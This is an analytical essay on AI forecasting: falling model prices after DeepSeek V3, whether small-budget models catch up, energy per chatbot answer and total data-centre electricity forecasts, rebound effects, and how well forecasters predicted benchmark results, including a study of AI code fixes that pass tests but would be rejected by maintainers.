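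In January 2025, investors took one cheap model as a sign that the economics of AI had changed. The final training run for DeepSeek's V3 model cost about $5.5 million, according to AI World, and the company had followed it with an open-weight reasoning model, R1. *Economic AI*, a commentary from the investment firm Robeco, describes the fear that cheaper technology would undermine leading American developers' business. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that DeepSeek's model was close to the existing trend.

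Epoch AI's data can be used to check the price customers paid, but not the cost of training. V3 came out in late December 2024 at $0.48 per million tokens. The fitted trends for models of similar ability give $0.41 and $0.43 for that date, but their closeness to V3's price isn't independent evidence that it was on trend, because V3 is one of the points used to fit them.

A fairer test uses only models released before V3. A line through Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the one other model that had already matched it on GPQA Diamond gives an expected price of $0.82. A line through the three earlier models at GPT-4o's level on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, gives $1.06. V3 cost $0.48, about half of what the trend implied, but the trend would have reached that price two or three months later anyway. Lines through two or three points are weak evidence, though later prices also fit Amodei's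 view. Within six weeks, Google was selling Gemini 2.0 Flash, which scored higher on both measures, for $0.18.

The investors' mistake is understandable because prices fall in jumps. In Zhu's index, a fifth of the total fall over a year and a half came in February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini both entered the data. Anyone who looked at prices just after such a month, without the earlier history, could mistake a normal drop for a break in the trend.

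### Will cheap models catch up?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that models trained or run on small budgets will come close to the best ones, even if the richest companies keep increasing their spending. Their argument starts from a scaling law that relates a model's loss *L* to its training compute *C*:

*L* = 1070 × *C*^−0.155 + 1.7

Each increase in compute lowers the loss by less, and no amount of compute brings it below 1.7. Suppose two developers each start with a budget of $1,000 per model. One keeps that budget fixed, while the other multiplies it by about 3.6 each year. For both, chips improve 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold.

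The gap in loss starts at zero and grows to about 0.20 after a little over three years. It then shrinks, because the richer developer has less left to gain. After ten years the gap is about 0.09, although one developer is spending $1,000 and the other almost $340 million.

Customers who only run models should catch up sooner. In the same argument, a tenfold fall in inference costs lets a customer run a model ten times larger, which corresponds to about 100 times the training compute. Gundlach and colleagues assume that inference becomes 9 times cheaper each year, the slowest rate in Epoch AI's 2025 series. At Zhu's 1.7-fold rate, catching up would take much longer.

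The assumption that both developers gain equally from better algorithms is also doubtful. Gundlach's later work on the origins of algorithmic progress found that the largest gains grow with the size of the training run, so a small developer would benefit less. If algorithms improve only 1.9-fold a year for the small developer, as Forethought estimated for a fixed amount of compute, the gap after ten years is about 0.17 instead of 0.09, and it still shrinks eventually, but much later.

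A small gap in loss may also matter more than it appears. If a job has many steps and any one mistake ruins it, a slightly more reliable model succeeds far more often. In the paper's calculations, such jobs prolong the advantage of large developers. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their model applies when developers use reinforcement learning or synthetic data. The scaling law describes how well models learn to predict a fixed body of human text, and these methods change what the models learn.

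The evidence they collected is mixed. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, models priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens moved closer to the best models. But when they compared models by size, as a rough substitute for training budget, the gap with the best models seemed to stay constant or even widen.

In more recent data, cheap and open models follow the frontier closely. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. By its count, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months, or 8 points on the ECI, behind since January 2026. A steady delay is a weaker result than the convergence *Meek Models* predicts, because a four-month delay means a wider gap in ability whenever the frontier moves faster.

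## Energy per answer and total electricity use

The criticism that AI forecasts ignore efficiency is most common for forecasts of electricity use. Estimates of the electricity used for a single chatbot answer fell about tenfold between 2023 and 2025, which seems to support the criticism, but total use rose. According to the IEA, data centres worldwide used 17 per cent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and those built for AI used 50 per cent more. Whether forecasts of total use are too high depends mainly on the fourth premise, that growth in use and heavier tasks will not cancel the efficiency gain.

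### One chatbot answer

In 2023 the researcher Alex de Vries estimated that one ChatGPT answer used about 3 Wh, roughly ten times as much as a Google search. Many researchers and journalists repeated the figure. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025) recalculated it from the arithmetic a model has to do. Generating a token takes about two operations for every weight the model uses. Epoch AI assumed that GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, used 100 billion weights per token and wrote 500 tokens per answer:

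2 × 100 billion × 500 = 10¹⁴ operations

An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but Epoch AI assumed that it manages only a tenth of that when serving users. The answer therefore takes about one second of a chip's time. Including its share of the server and the building, each chip draws up to 1,500 watts, and about 70 per cent of that on average:

1,500 watts × 0.7 × 1 second = 1,050 watt-seconds ≈ 0.3 Wh

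Several of these inputs are guesses, and Epoch AI accepts that other assumptions could give anything from 0.1 to 4 Wh.

Most of the drop from 3 Wh to 0.3 Wh per answer came from correcting earlier assumptions. De Vries relied on a calculation that assumed answers of 2,000 tokens, while the average in a large collection of chatbot conversations was under 300. If energy use is proportional to answer length, replacing 2,000 tokens with Epoch AI's figure of 500 lowers the estimate from 3 Wh to 0.75 Wh. Newer chips, a smaller model and a lower assumed power draw account for the remaining factor of 2.5. Efficiency therefore improved much less than the roughly threefold a year implied by treating the two estimates as a trend.

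Google's figures are better evidence of a trend because the company measured its own machines with one method. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, 2025) found that the median text prompt to Gemini, Google's assistant, used 0.24 Wh in May 2025, 1/33 of the figure a year earlier. They attribute a factor of 23 of the reduction to better models and a factor of 1.4 to busier machines.

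The AI chips used 0.14 Wh of the 0.24 Wh total, the servers' ordinary processors and memory used 0.06 Wh, idle spare machines used 0.02 Wh, and cooling and other overhead used 0.02 Wh. Counting only the chips, and only in the most efficient data centres, would have given 0.10 Wh, so estimates for the same service can differ by a factor of 2.4 depending on what they include.

The 33-fold fall implies that the median Gemini prompt used about 8 Wh in May 2024, well over twice de Vries's estimate of 3 Wh for ChatGPT a year earlier. Either Gemini was then much less efficient than ChatGPT, or de Vries's estimate was more reasonable than it now looks.

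Part of the fall may also come from how Elsworth and colleagues define the median. They rank Google's models by average energy per prompt, find the model that served the middle prompt, and report that model's average. In a hypothetical case, a large model uses 5 Wh per prompt and a small one uses 0.25 Wh. If the small model's share of prompts rises from 45 to 55 per cent, the median falls 20-fold, but the mean falls only from 2.9 to 2.4 Wh. Google introduced smaller models distilled from its larger ones but published no mean, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the 33-fold fall came from moving users between models, a shift that a company can mostly make only once.

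### What the median leaves out

Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a few prompts, such as those with very many tokens, use a disproportionate share of the energy. The median makes sense for describing a typical user, but total energy use depends on the mean, which was 2.7 times the median in Garland and Heneghan's simulation.

Long reasoning is one cause of the difference. In *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, researchers at Microsoft estimate 0.31 Wh for a median query to a large model and 3.91 Wh when the answer is 15 times longer. If one answer in ten were that long and the rest were typical, the average would be 0.67 Wh, more than double the median.

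Long inputs can use even more energy. Epoch AI estimated about 2.5 Wh for a question with 10,000 tokens of text, the length of a long magazine article, and almost 40 Wh for one with 100,000 tokens. Agents that work on large computer programs often handle inputs of that size, although caching lets them avoid much of the repeated work. Google's figure covers only text prompts, so it excludes video generation.

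The estimate of 0.3 Wh per answer excludes training. Epoch AI put the power needed to train models like GPT-4o at 20 to 25 megawatts (MW) for about three months, or roughly 49 GWh. At a billion messages a day and 0.3 Wh each, answering ChatGPT's users took 12.5 MW, or 81 GWh over the model's first nine months. Spreading the training energy over those messages would raise the energy per answer to about 0.5 Wh. That figure still excludes the experiments before a final training run, which use many times as much computing as the run itself. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message to a free chatbot, including a share of the energy spent on developing the model.

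| Estimate | Wh per answer | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| De Vries, 2023 | 3 | ChatGPT, assuming very long answers |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 0.3 | GPT-4o, 500-token answer |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 2.5 to 40 | The same with 10,000 to 100,000 tokens of input |
| Elsworth and colleagues | 0.24 | Median Gemini text prompt, May 2025 |
| Microsoft researchers, 2025 | 0.31 | Median query to a large model |
| Microsoft researchers, 2025 | 3.91 | Answer 15 times longer |
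| Ostrovsky | 0.6 | Free chatbot, with a share of development |

Ordinary text answers account for little of AI's electricity use, even at the largest plausible volume. Ten billion messages a day at 0.6 Wh each would need 250 MW. Ostrovsky reports that AI computing worldwide drew tens of gigawatts (GW, each 1,000 MW) in mid-2026, about a hundred times more. The IEA similarly estimates that if simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1 per cent of what data centres use.

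The people who multiplied 3 Wh by a billion users and the critics who corrected the figure to 0.3 Wh were therefore arguing about a small part of total electricity use. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter article by a peer reviewer of the IEA's 2025 report on AI, notes that analysts now have good data on chatbot queries but little idea of the energy used by agents, business software and video.

The IEA's figures allow a rough estimate of how much use has outgrown the energy savings. If energy for a given task fell tenfold in 2025 while AI-focused data centres used 1.5 times as much electricity, the amount of work they did, measured in tasks of fixed difficulty, rose 15-fold. The major providers reported three times as many active users, so each user would have accounted for about five times as much work as a year before, through more requests, more demanding ones or both. This is only an order-of-magnitude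 estimate because it assumes that all AI-focused centres only answer users, whereas some of them train models.

### When savings raise the total

Rebound, the extra use that follows a fall in unit cost, determines how much of a saving on each answer survives in the total. Let *u* be the energy per unit of use, and suppose that use grows as *u* falls:

use ∝ *u*^(−ε)

The exponent ε (epsilon) measures how strongly people respond. Total energy is use multiplied by *u*:

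total ∝ *u*^(−ε) × *u* = *u*^(1−ε)

| ε | Use after a tenfold gain | Total after a tenfold gain | Total after a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 10 times | 1 | 1 |
| 1.3 | 20 times | 2.0 | 7.9 |

A tenfold efficiency gain thus cuts total electricity use to about a third when ε is 0.5 and doubles it when ε is 1.3. Economists call the case where ε is above 1 the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal.

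Any growth that would have happened without the efficiency gain multiplies all these totals by the same factor. A snapshot forecast that predicts this growth correctly but ignores both efficiency and rebound will be too high if ε is below 1, too low if it is above 1, and right if it equals 1. After several years of rapid gains, small differences in ε lead to very large differences in the total. After a thousandfold efficiency improvement, the total is about 250 times larger at an ε of 1.3 than at 0.5.

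One weakness of the formula is that customers respond to prices, and most never see how much energy they use. Electricity is a small part of what AI computing costs. In a hypothetical case, electricity makes up 10 per cent of a token's price, and engineers cut electricity per token tenfold without saving chip time. The price falls by only 9 per cent. With a price response of 1.3, use rises by 13 per cent, and total electricity still falls by almost 90 per cent. If a better algorithm cuts both chip time and electricity tenfold, the price can fall tenfold, in which case total electricity use doubles. Efficient cooling should therefore cause much less rebound than efficient models.

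### What is known about ε

Nobody has measured ε for AI's electricity use directly. The nearest evidence comes from the markets where software developers buy tokens.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, used daily price differences between companies that sell access to the same model. A 1 per cent lower price was associated with slightly more than 1 per cent more tokens. Some of those tokens came from customers who switched sellers, which would not happen if prices fell across the whole market. Demirer and colleagues therefore see limited scope for a Jevons effect in the short run. They warn that demand may also affect prices, which they could not fully correct for. Day-to-day changes also don't capture the effect of new products that companies build because tokens have become cheap, since building them may take months.

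Growth in the use of a single product can be a misleading guide to growth in total electricity use. OpenAI discounted two of its models, Terra and Luna, from 27 July to 14 August 2026. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, daily use on the company's marketplace rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna. Most of the gain in share came from other developers' models, so electricity use probably rose far less than use of the two discounted models. Nearly a third of the customers who tried a discounted model kept using one.

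*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, describes demand as inelastic overall. It also reports that customers used the cheapest and fastest models for many more tasks, with longer inputs and more repetitions, so total use of those models rose sharply. Both can be true because businesses with important work pay for the better model regardless of price.

Long-run growth points to a much higher number. Zhang and colleagues report that OpenRouter handled 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 and 164 trillion in October 2026, while the quality-adjusted price fell by about 70 per cent a year. If falling prices caused all of that growth, ε would be close to 3:

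ln(164 trillion / 12 billion) / (2.7 years × ln(1/0.3)) ≈ 9.5 / 3.2 ≈ 3

This surely overestimates the rebound. The marketplace was young in 2024, and agents later created uses for tokens that hardly existed before at any price. The evidence is consistent with a short-run ε somewhat below 1 and a long-run ε above 1, but establishes neither. The fourth premise is therefore unproven for electricity, and a critic who assumes it is assuming the answer to the main question.

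### Counting chips instead of answers

Forecasters can avoid energy per answer altogether by counting equipment. Berkeley Lab's June 2026 update, by Smith and colleagues, starts from the number of servers that manufacturers ship each year and removes them after a fixed lifetime:

servers in use = last year's servers + new shipments − shipments from one lifetime ago

It then multiplies the count by each server's average power, working and idle, and by the data centre's PUE.

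In an invented example, a company runs 100,000 inference servers rated at 10 kW. They work 20 per cent of the time, drawing 70 per cent of rated power, and otherwise idle at 20 per cent:

10 kW × (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 3 kW

With a PUE of 1.14, the servers use about 3 TWh a year. This calculation does not include the number of answers. If a better model needs a tenth of the computing and customers ask ten times as many questions, electricity use stays the same. If they ask no more than before, utilisation falls from 20 to 2 per cent, but average power falls by only 30 per cent, from 3 kW to 2.1 kW, because the servers use most of their electricity while idle. To save more, the company would have to switch servers off or buy fewer of them.

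The critics' first premise, that the forecast holds efficiency fixed, therefore doesn't apply to energy per answer in this kind of forecast. Expectations about efficiency still affect the forecast through chip shipments. Companies order chips for the amount of work they expect, and they will cut orders if model efficiency improves faster than they planned and demand doesn't rise as well.

Chip orders reach only six months to two years ahead. Beyond that, market analysts estimate the number of chips by dividing forecast sales revenue by an expected price. In recent editions of the data, the number of AI chips expected to ship in 2030 fell by as much as half while the revenue forecast rose substantially, because manufacturers are moving to fewer, more powerful and more expensive chips. To handle this, Smith and colleagues treat every high-end chip sold after 2026 as if it were a B300, a current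 Nvidia model. They hold its power fixed, arguing that silicon supply limits production and that power rises with silicon area. This assumption is still based on a single point in time, but it is better founded than assuming fixed energy per answer.

The update shows how much some of the other assumptions matter. Its reference case for US data centres in 2030 is 649 TWh.

| Change to the reference case | US data centres in 2030 (TWh) |
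|---|---|
| None | 649 |
| 15 per cent fewer AI chips | 578 |
| AI servers last four years instead of five | 590 |
| 15 per cent more custom-designed AI chips | 664 |
| Inference servers 30 per cent utilised, AI servers idle at 30 per cent of rated power | 782 |
| All low assumptions together | 521 |
| All high assumptions together | 843 |

The largest single change comes from idle power and utilisation. Some industry experts told the researchers that idle AI servers could draw as much as half their rated power because operators keep them ready to respond quickly. A hardware designer at a chip manufacturer supported the original figure of 20 per cent but did not confirm that customers leave the settings unchanged.

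The reference case also assumes that every custom AI chip goes to the United States, although Google rents out such chips in other places, including Taiwan and the Netherlands. Mytton adds that agents do much of their work, such as searching databases and running programs, on ordinary processors, so a forecaster who counts only AI chips will miss part of the load.

### How the forecasts have moved

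None of the three main forecasters has lowered its central projection by much, even though energy per task was falling at least tenfold a year. If they had been ignoring efficiency, their later projections should have come down as it improved.

| Forecast | Area | 2028 (TWh) | 2030 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Lab, December 2024 | US | 325 to 580 | not given |
| Berkeley Lab, June 2026 | US | 464 | 649 (521 to 843) |
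| EPRI, 2026 | US | not given | 383 to 793 |
| IEA, 2025 | US | not given | 426 |
| IEA, 2025 | World | not given | 945 |
| IEA, 2026 | World | not given | 950 |

Berkeley Lab's new estimate for 2024, 192 TWh, is at the low end of the range it had published for that year. Smith and colleagues attribute this to lower reported shipments of AI chips and new assumptions about how much power inference servers draw. Their figure for 2028 is still in the middle of the earlier range, partly because revisions offset each other. They have roughly halved the utilisation they assume for inference servers, which lowers the forecast. But they also expect 20 per cent more server shipments in 2028 than they previously forecast, and newer AI servers have higher rated power, both of which raise it.

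To reach the 2030 figure of 649 TWh, US data-centre electricity use would have to grow by more than 22 per cent a year. It rose by 14 per cent in 2024, and six more years at that rate would take it to about 420 TWh. Smith and colleagues expect growth of 22 per cent in 2025 and 29 per cent in 2026, since companies have already ordered many of the machines.

*Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), projects that data centres will use 9 to 17 per cent of US electricity by 2030, up from 4 to 5 per cent. Its scenarios are based on data centres in operation, under construction and announced. The projected range is 60 per cent higher than in EPRI's previous scenarios, an increase EPRI attributes to faster construction. Mytton treats these numbers as a signal of what developers want, because an announced data centre is only a claim on land, equipment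 and power, and many announced projects may never open.

The IEA barely changed its projected world total for 2030. But it lowered its high scenario for the next few years, according to *The IEA Weighs in*, because shortages of chips, grid connections and electrical equipment limit how fast anyone can build. The IEA thinks use could exceed its projection after 2030.

These forecasts are hard to reconcile. If Berkeley Lab is right about the United States and the IEA is right about the world, American data centres will use 68 per cent of the global total in 2030, and use elsewhere will have grown by only about a fifth since 2025. In its 2025 report, the IEA expected a US share of about 45 per cent. Smith and colleagues attribute the gap of more than 200 TWh between the two US figures to different assumptions about chip shipments, although the methods are similar. At present, uncertainty about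 how many chips companies will buy affects these forecasts more than research findings on energy per answer do.

### The incentive to save and the incentive to grow

Koomey and Masanet warn against alarming projections, and the 2010s support them, since data centres kept their electricity use nearly flat through years of rapid growth. They also argue that wasted computing costs money, so the more companies spend on AI, the more they gain by removing waste. For instance, work on the low-level programs that run on AI chips helped cut the cost of serving a model by 20 per cent, according to OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6*. The company expects such improvements to come faster as its models improve and work more independently. The Microsoft researchers project a further 8- to 20-fold reduction in energy per query from measures that are already foreseeable. Mytton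 doubts the upper ends of the published ranges because of such efficiency gains.

De Vries and others reply that developers use efficiency gains to grow. According to Ostrovsky's summary, larger models and the demand they attract have outweighed the gains from better software and chips, and the power needed to train a frontier model has roughly doubled every year. If that trend continued to the end of the decade, AI data centres in the United States could need 100 GW, compared with the 120 GW that all of American industry used on average in 2025.

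The incentive to save money can itself support this second view. If a company has more demand than its chips can serve, halving the computing per answer will let it serve twice as many customers, raising its income while its electricity bill stays the same. The IEA expects a shortage of the memory used in AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027. During such shortages, total electricity use depends on how many chips companies can obtain and power, and efficiency determines how much work those chips do. The incentive to save money would start to lower electricity use once companies had more computing than customers wanted. Mytton partly agrees, writing that if demand is elastic, cheaper inference will increase total use even as the energy per task falls.

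Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, worked out the conditions under which each side would be right. They added an AI sector to the Global Change Analysis Model (GCAM), which simulates how the economy and the energy system develop together, and ran it for the United States up to 2050. Electricity *E* is the amount of computing *S* multiplied by the energy per operation γ:

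*E*(*t*) = *S*(*t*) × γ(*t*)

The baseline in Kim and colleagues' forecast holds γ fixed, which makes it a snapshot forecast. It has AI data centres using about 420 TWh in 2030 and 830 TWh in 2050. In the "Rapid" scenario, efficiency doubles every 2.34 years until 2035 and then levels off. Electricity use falls so low in this scenario that Kim and colleagues call the result implausible and keep it only as a limiting case. In the "Slow" scenario, efficiency follows a chip trend of roughly 180 per cent a decade, and electricity use falls by less.

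Apart from efficiency, the most important factor in the model is how quickly AI use grows as people become richer. Kim and colleagues express this as an income elasticity, the percentage by which use rises when income rises by 1 per cent. Raising the elasticity from 2.5 to 3.5 increased electricity use around 2050 by about 150 per cent. Growth in demand outweighs slow efficiency gains at moderate elasticities, but outweighs rapid gains only at very high ones.

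How long efficiency gains last matters as much as how fast they are. If income grows by 2 per cent a year and the elasticity is 2.5, AI use grows by about 5 per cent a year. Efficiency that doubles every 2.34 years improves by 34 per cent a year, so electricity use falls by about 22 per cent a year. Once the gains stop, electricity use rises by 5 per cent a year. If efficiency instead improved by only 3 per cent a year, electricity use would rise by about 2 per cent a year. Koomey, Masanet and Mytton would be right while efficiency improved faster than AI use grew, and de Vries would be right after that.

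When Kim and colleagues varied how strongly demand responds to price, their estimate of electricity use changed by no more than 5 per cent. This is weak evidence against a large rebound, because they held efficiency fixed and so left out the large fall in cost that would cause one. They also assumed the elasticities, based on studies of internet services and similar industries, and doubled the energy per operation to match observed electricity use.

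The model is also limited because it measures AI use in arithmetic operations. A better chip lowers γ, but an algorithm that answers the same question with a tenth of the operations does not. Kim and colleagues estimate that chips have improved about 1.3-fold a year, whereas the IEA's figure for energy per task is at least tenfold. γ therefore leaves out most of the recent efficiency gain, as well as the growth in tasks that has so far more than offset it.

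## Predicting what AI will be able to do from what it cannot do now

Some of the growth in demand for computing comes from work that AI could not do a year or two earlier, such as long programming tasks. Critics say a list of AI's current failures is therefore a poor forecast of what it will be able to do. Their claim is easier to check than the one about electricity, because many people recorded numerical forecasts of AI test scores and others later compared them with the results.

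### Four benchmarks, one year later

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores that any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The MATH benchmark contains competition mathematics problems, and MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions from school to professional level. Something Something v2 tests how well a system identifies actions in short videos. Adversarial CIFAR-10 tests whether an image classifier still works on pictures altered to fool it.

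| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results fell outside the forecasters' 90 per cent intervals. The best score on MATH had been 6.9 per cent, and the forecasters expected it to nearly double in a year and to reach about 52 per cent in 2025. It reached that level three years early.

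The MATH result also depended on lucky timing, because it came from Minerva, a Google model published on the day the forecasts closed. Had they closed a day earlier, the best score would have been about 7 per cent, and the same forecasters would have looked too optimistic. But a second group of experienced forecasters, whom Steinhardt paid separately, had given only about a one in four chance that the score would pass 50 per cent even by 2026.

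Forecasts made after this surprise were better. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) scored predictions made in July 2022 for June 2023. AI systems scored 69.6 per cent on MATH and 86.4 per cent on MMLU, at the 41st and 66th percentiles of Steinhardt's own forecasts. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did slightly better than Steinhardt, but Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU was only 72.5 per cent.

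Steinhardt listed improvements researchers could plausibly make, such as larger models and better step-by-step reasoning, and estimated how much each would add. This approach assumes that a model's failures have causes, some of which people already know how to remove. The list left out one important source of improvement, the additional data that larger models would train on. Most of the listed improvements happened, although Steinhardt had expected only some of them to.

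### The Olympiad at 2.3 per cent

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records on mostly geopolitical questions, for a tournament about threats to humanity. By 2025 it could score 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

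| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

An event with a probability of 2.3 per cent sometimes happens, so one such miss proves little. Four misses in the same direction are stronger evidence, but not as strong as four independent misses would be, because the same advances in language models led to all four.

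Across all 38 questions, which also covered weapons and climate technology, individual forecasters did no better than a rule of predicting no change. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that move slowly. The forecasters were also too optimistic about other technologies. Experts expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. A snapshot forecast is therefore a sensible default for many subjects unless there is a reason to expect change, such as the measured trend in AI benchmarks. Even the median of all the tournament's forecasts, which was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, did not beat a rule of extending the current trend.

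### Forecasts one year ahead

Some people have since predicted benchmark results quite well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the predictions of 421 survey respondents, most of whom expected AI to advance quickly.

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
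| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

A forecaster who assumed that scores would stay at their starting levels would have been too low on all five benchmarks. The median forecast was closer on every one, and on software repairs it was too high. Its largest error was on Cybench. Epoch AI attributes this partly to respondents who pointed out how hard the benchmark was instead of extending the existing trend, which is the reasoning the critics object to. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores in hacking, so they misjudged the companies rather than the models.

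Most forecasters did worse the next year. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own. He had expected a FrontierMath score of 32 per cent by the end of 2026, which was higher than most people expected, but the best model reached 94 per cent by September.

Mathematical research was the largest surprise. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions with a $1 million prize each, was about 2054. In August and September 2025, the expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or substantially help to, by 2027. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one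 in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

Some of the panel's low estimates reflected the prize's rules, which require at least two years between publication and award. Several panellists thought this alone made 2027 almost impossible. Others argued from AI's current failures, and one wrote that the present generation of AI did not seem able to do creative mathematical work at all.

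Models came close to the panel's most recent forecasts of ability almost at once. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May, experts and superforecasters predicted the best time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year, at 80 per cent success instead of the usual 50. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, so most of the increase that the experts had predicted over eight months came within three weeks.

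### Humanity's Last Exam

To create the test Humanity's Last Exam, the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI collected difficult questions from specialists in many disciplines and kept only those that the leading models of the time failed. When Phan and colleagues presented the test in *Humanity's Last Exam* in January 2025, the best model scored 8 per cent on the full set. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2 per cent with tools.

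Tools account for some of the rise, since the exam is easier for a model that can look things up or run a program than for one that must answer from memory. The questions were also imperfect, and the test's makers have since issued a refined set of 1,000, called HLE-Diamond. In October 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis reported that another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, had scored 68 per cent on this set, so flawed questions do not explain the high scores.

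Low scores are easy to misread because percentages compress progress near zero. The odds, or right answers per wrong answer, give a better picture. Eight per cent is 8 right for every 92 wrong, or odds of 0.087, and 74.2 per cent is odds of 2.9:

2.9 / 0.087 ≈ 33-fold in 22 months, or a doubling about every 4.4 months

Suppose that a model starts at 2 per cent on some test and that the odds double with each new version. The scores would then run:

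2, 4, 8, 14, 25, 40, 57, 72 per cent

The rate is the same throughout, but the first two steps add only 6 points in total and look like failure, while the last two add 32 and look like a breakthrough. Todd says his forecasts were low partly because he had not fully appreciated that going from 2 to 4 per cent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20. A benchmark built from questions that every current model gets wrong starts at the flat end of this curve by design.

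### Radiologists and other forecasts of use

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the prediction as missed. Software did become good at finding disease in medical images, as Hinton expected, but his advice about training made sense only if reading images was most of a radiologist's job. Radiologists also decide which scan a patient needs, carry out procedures, discuss doubtful cases with other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis, and an accuracy score on a set of images doesn't measure any of that work.

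Of the five predictions that AI Forecast Ledger had settled by September 2026, four had failed because they were too optimistic, including one that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. These failures do not necessarily contradict Todd, because the ledger collects the loudest public predictions, and the people who make them are not a fair sample of forecasters. Todd also found company leaders slightly too optimistic, though someone who read their "in six months" as six to eighteen months would have forecast well.

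An Open Philanthropy analysis of Metaculus forecasts also found that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of training compute, AI publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. The analyst doubted that all of these measures are very informative about AI progress. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, sees a similar pattern in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario written in 2021. Its technical forecasts proved accurate, including one that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, but most of its political and cultural forecasts did not.

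The pattern of ability arriving earlier than forecast and use arriving later has exceptions. Respondents to Epoch AI's survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. Part of that miss came from an outdated starting figure, but even threefold growth from the correct figure, the top of the range that many respondents assumed, would have given only about $19 billion. The same people expected 2 per cent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share. Customers can buy a subscription the day a model comes out, while a hospital must first satisfy regulators, insurers and staff.

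### Code that passes the tests

In SWE-bench Verified, a model tries to fix a reported bug in a real open-source program, and automated tests check the fix. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examined whether the maintainers of such programs would accept the fixes. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written contributions and would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests.

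Maintainers disagree and sometimes turn down good work, so METR also had them judge repairs written by people and adjusted for how often they rejected those. The result was still about half. According to a summary of the study on daily.dev, the reasons for rejection included poor code quality and damage to other parts of the program. Some repairs did not do their main job, even though they had passed.

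At this rate, an agent that passes 60 per cent of the tests would produce acceptable repairs for about 30 per cent of the faults. Forecasters could estimate future usefulness by halving benchmark scores only if this ratio held, and it may not. METR found some evidence, weaker than its main result, that quality as maintainers judge it is improving more slowly than the scores.

The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had one attempt each. A human programmer would read the maintainer's objections and try again, so METR does not describe the result as a fundamental limit on ability. Test scores can also understate ability. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that the tests in such benchmarks often check for one particular change, so they can fail a repair that solves the problem in another way.

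### A training method the models had not seen

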